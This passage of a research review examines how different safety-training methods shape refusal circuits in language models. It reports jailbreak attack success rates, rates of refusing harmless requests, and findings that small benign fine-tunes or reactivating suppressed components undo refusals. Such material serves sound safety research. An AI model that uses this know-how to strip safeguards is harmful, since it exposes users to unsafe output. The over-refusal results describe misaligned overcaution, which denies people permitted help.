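Nguyen and colleagues studied refusals directly. They took the base versions of three models and used three methods to teach each one to refuse harmful requests: plain SFT, SFT on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and ORPO, which is preference optimization, not RL. They left out methods that generate new data during training so that the data would match across methods.

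The researchers measured each component's contribution by copying its activity from one prompt into another and recording how much the tendency to refuse changed. The table shows these results alongside the success rate of attacks from StrongREJECT, a standard test, and how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Components with the largest effect on refusal |
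|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | One attention head, which works against refusal |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | One late MLP |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | Several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% | Many, with similar effects |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% | A few MLPs, with uneven effects |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | Many, with similar effects |
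| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% | Late MLPs |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% | MLPs, including one that works against refusal |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | Late MLPs |

In Llama, plain imitation (SFT) made refusal depend heavily on one component, while ORPO spread it out. In Gemma, plain SFT spread refusal as evenly as ORPO did, and the model with the most uneven circuit, which was trained on reasoning, was much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These results don't clearly support the idea that imitated safety is fragile because it is concentrated. ORPO also trained on a different selection of data from the two SFT methods, so the objective may not explain all of ORPO's safety advantage.

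Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal to be spread over many components, separable from general ability, and correctable with small edits. No method achieved all three. ORPO resisted attacks best overall but refused about a third of the harmless requests. SFT with reasoning refused fewer harmless requests than plain SFT in every model, but its longer answers take more compute to generate.

How separable refusal was from the ability to answer knowledge questions seemed to depend more on the model than on the training method. Pushing Llama's internal state towards refusal cut its accuracy on these questions from 28–36% to 0–4%, regardless of training method. The same kind of push barely affected Gemma's accuracy.

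Concentrating refusal in a few components could make it more or less durable. If many components support refusal, losing one matters less. But fine-tuning changes many components at once, so it can disrupt a spread-out circuit in more places. Nguyen and colleagues didn't train their models further, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then turn that recognition into a refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, separated these steps in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They tested recognition with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a prompt is harmful. The probes worked about as well on the base models as on the tuned ones. Post-training mainly changed the second step. In all 18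 pairs, the MLPs pushed harder towards refusal words when the prompt was harmful, and the share of this push that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from a median of 23% to 64%.

In six reasoning models, the push towards refusal stayed weak during reasoning and became strong only as the answer began. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the push was about as strong at the start of the answer. A model that has learned to reason about a safety policy may therefore still rely on a short, late step to turn its conclusion into a refusal.

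Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning damages this late step. They examined the Llama model that had lost many of its refusals after training on 100 ordinary examples. They read the internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last. Before the fine-tuning, refusal words overtook compliant ones in the late layers. Afterwards, refusal words still gained strength, but compliant words gained it earlier and ended up stronger.

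They then copied the internal state of the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal, which is nearly guaranteed because this state determines the next token. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying those states had much less effect because the damaged model's remaining layers turned them towards compliance.

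Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. For a group of weights $\theta_b$, they averaged the products of gradients over harmful prompts $x_i$ and their refusals $y_i$:

$$F_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{\theta_b} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The largest eigenvalue of $F_b$ measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Safety training lowered it about 100-fold in most layers. The benign fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP, compared with 1.2-fold for a model trained to answer science questions.

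They interpret the increase as a sign that the path from recognition to refusal had become fragile. The increase may partly be a result of the damage rather than its cause, because gradients are close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse and grow as it becomes less certain. That wouldn't explain why the increase was limited to the last layers, though. Sensitivity was also low before fine-tuning, yet the refusals were easy to remove, which is a reason not to use this measure to predict durability.

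Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that harm can remain detectable in a model's internal state after much longer training. They gave models the beginning of a harmful answer, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and used a probe to read the internal state at that marker. After 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning on Gemma-2-9B, the probe still flagged more than 99% of harmful answers given their first 100 tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful text, it flagged about 90% in Gemma and nearly all in Llama-2.

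The refusals were far less durable. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma trained on the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues proposed, which teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. It initially refused to continue about 90% of harmful answers 100 tokens in, but after 50 steps of benign fine-tuning it refused only 10%.

The probe results are weaker evidence of surviving safety training than they seem, because models can recognize harmful text without safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained probes on safe models and applied them after fine-tuning had damaged the models' refusals. In Llama models, the probes still scored a random harmful prompt above a random benign one between 89% and nearly 100% of the time. But on this measure, probes also scored 91% to 94% on three base models with no safety training, compared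 with 95% to 98% on their aligned versions, so most of the surviving signal came from pretraining. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) likewise found scores above 97% in the late layers of three coding models that complied with most harmful requests.

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal during instruction tuning. This direction drifted in every model tested, most of all early in training. Further training seems to leave a model's knowledge of harm largely intact while changing how the model acts on it. Neither SFT nor RL had to teach that knowledge, so its survival isn't evidence that safety learned by either method is harder to erase.

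### Two opposite predictions

If RL teaches safety through a smaller change that mostly reuses structures built in pretraining, the safety could be hard to remove, because later training would have to disturb structures that other abilities also need. It could just as well be easy to reverse, because a small change in the opposite direction would be enough.

Several observations support the first prediction. Models learn to recognise harm in pretraining, and they still recognise it after fine-tuning removes their refusals. The skills that Feng and colleagues introduced in pretraining lasted longer. The natural answers studied by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also lasted longer, and they needed smaller weight changes than stock refusals. The GRPO models of He and colleagues resisted insecure code better than the SFT models. This would also fit the prediction if the GRPO models reused more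 existing structure, but nobody has shown that they did.

Other observations favour the second. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights barely changed. The components that produced toxic text remained, and the model had only learned to avoid activating them. Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by reactivating them.

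In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers removed a model's refusals, then made it safe again with a small LoRA update guided by probes. After they fine-tuned it on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one version and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had Meta's full safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning overrode the small update, but they haven't tested this. Meta's model had also had far more safety training, so the size of the update isn't the only difference.

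*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that SFT can also work by reusing existing structure, though it studied a different behaviour, in which models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads undid 69% to 92% of these changes. The heads already existed in the base models. SFT on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints, was enough to make a base model follow hints in chat as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. A final RL stage then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 tests. If refusals work similarly, both methods may mostly adjust when a model uses circuits it already has, and a few hundred unrelated examples could change this again.

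### Why a circuit map can't decide durability

Mapping the components that produce refusal does not measure how close the model is to complying. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is higher than its compliance score. The refusal score is $g \times h$, where $h$ is how strongly the model detects harm and $g$ is how strongly its late layers turn that detection into refusal. Before safety training, $h = 2$, $g = 1$ and the compliance score is 4, so the model complies.

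Safety training raises $g$ to 2.5 in one copy and to 4 in another. Both copies refuse because their refusal scores, now 5 and 8, exceed the compliance score of 4. The same components are responsible in both, and a probe for harm gives the same reading. If later training raises the compliance score to 7, the first copy complies and the second still refuses, so the smaller change is easier to reverse here. The first copy's failure resembles what Guo and colleagues saw, where the refusal signal survived but compliance overtook it.

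The result could be different if the safety training had changed different components. Suppose the first copy's refusals depended on components that the later data never activate, and the second copy's depended on components that those data weaken. Later training could then leave the first copy's $g$ at 2.5 and lower the second's from 4 to 1.5. If the compliance score stayed at 4, the second copy would comply, because its refusal score would be 3. The first would still refuse, with a refusal score of 5, even though its safety training had made the smaller change. A circuit map made at handoff can't be used to predict which outcome will occur without information about the later data.
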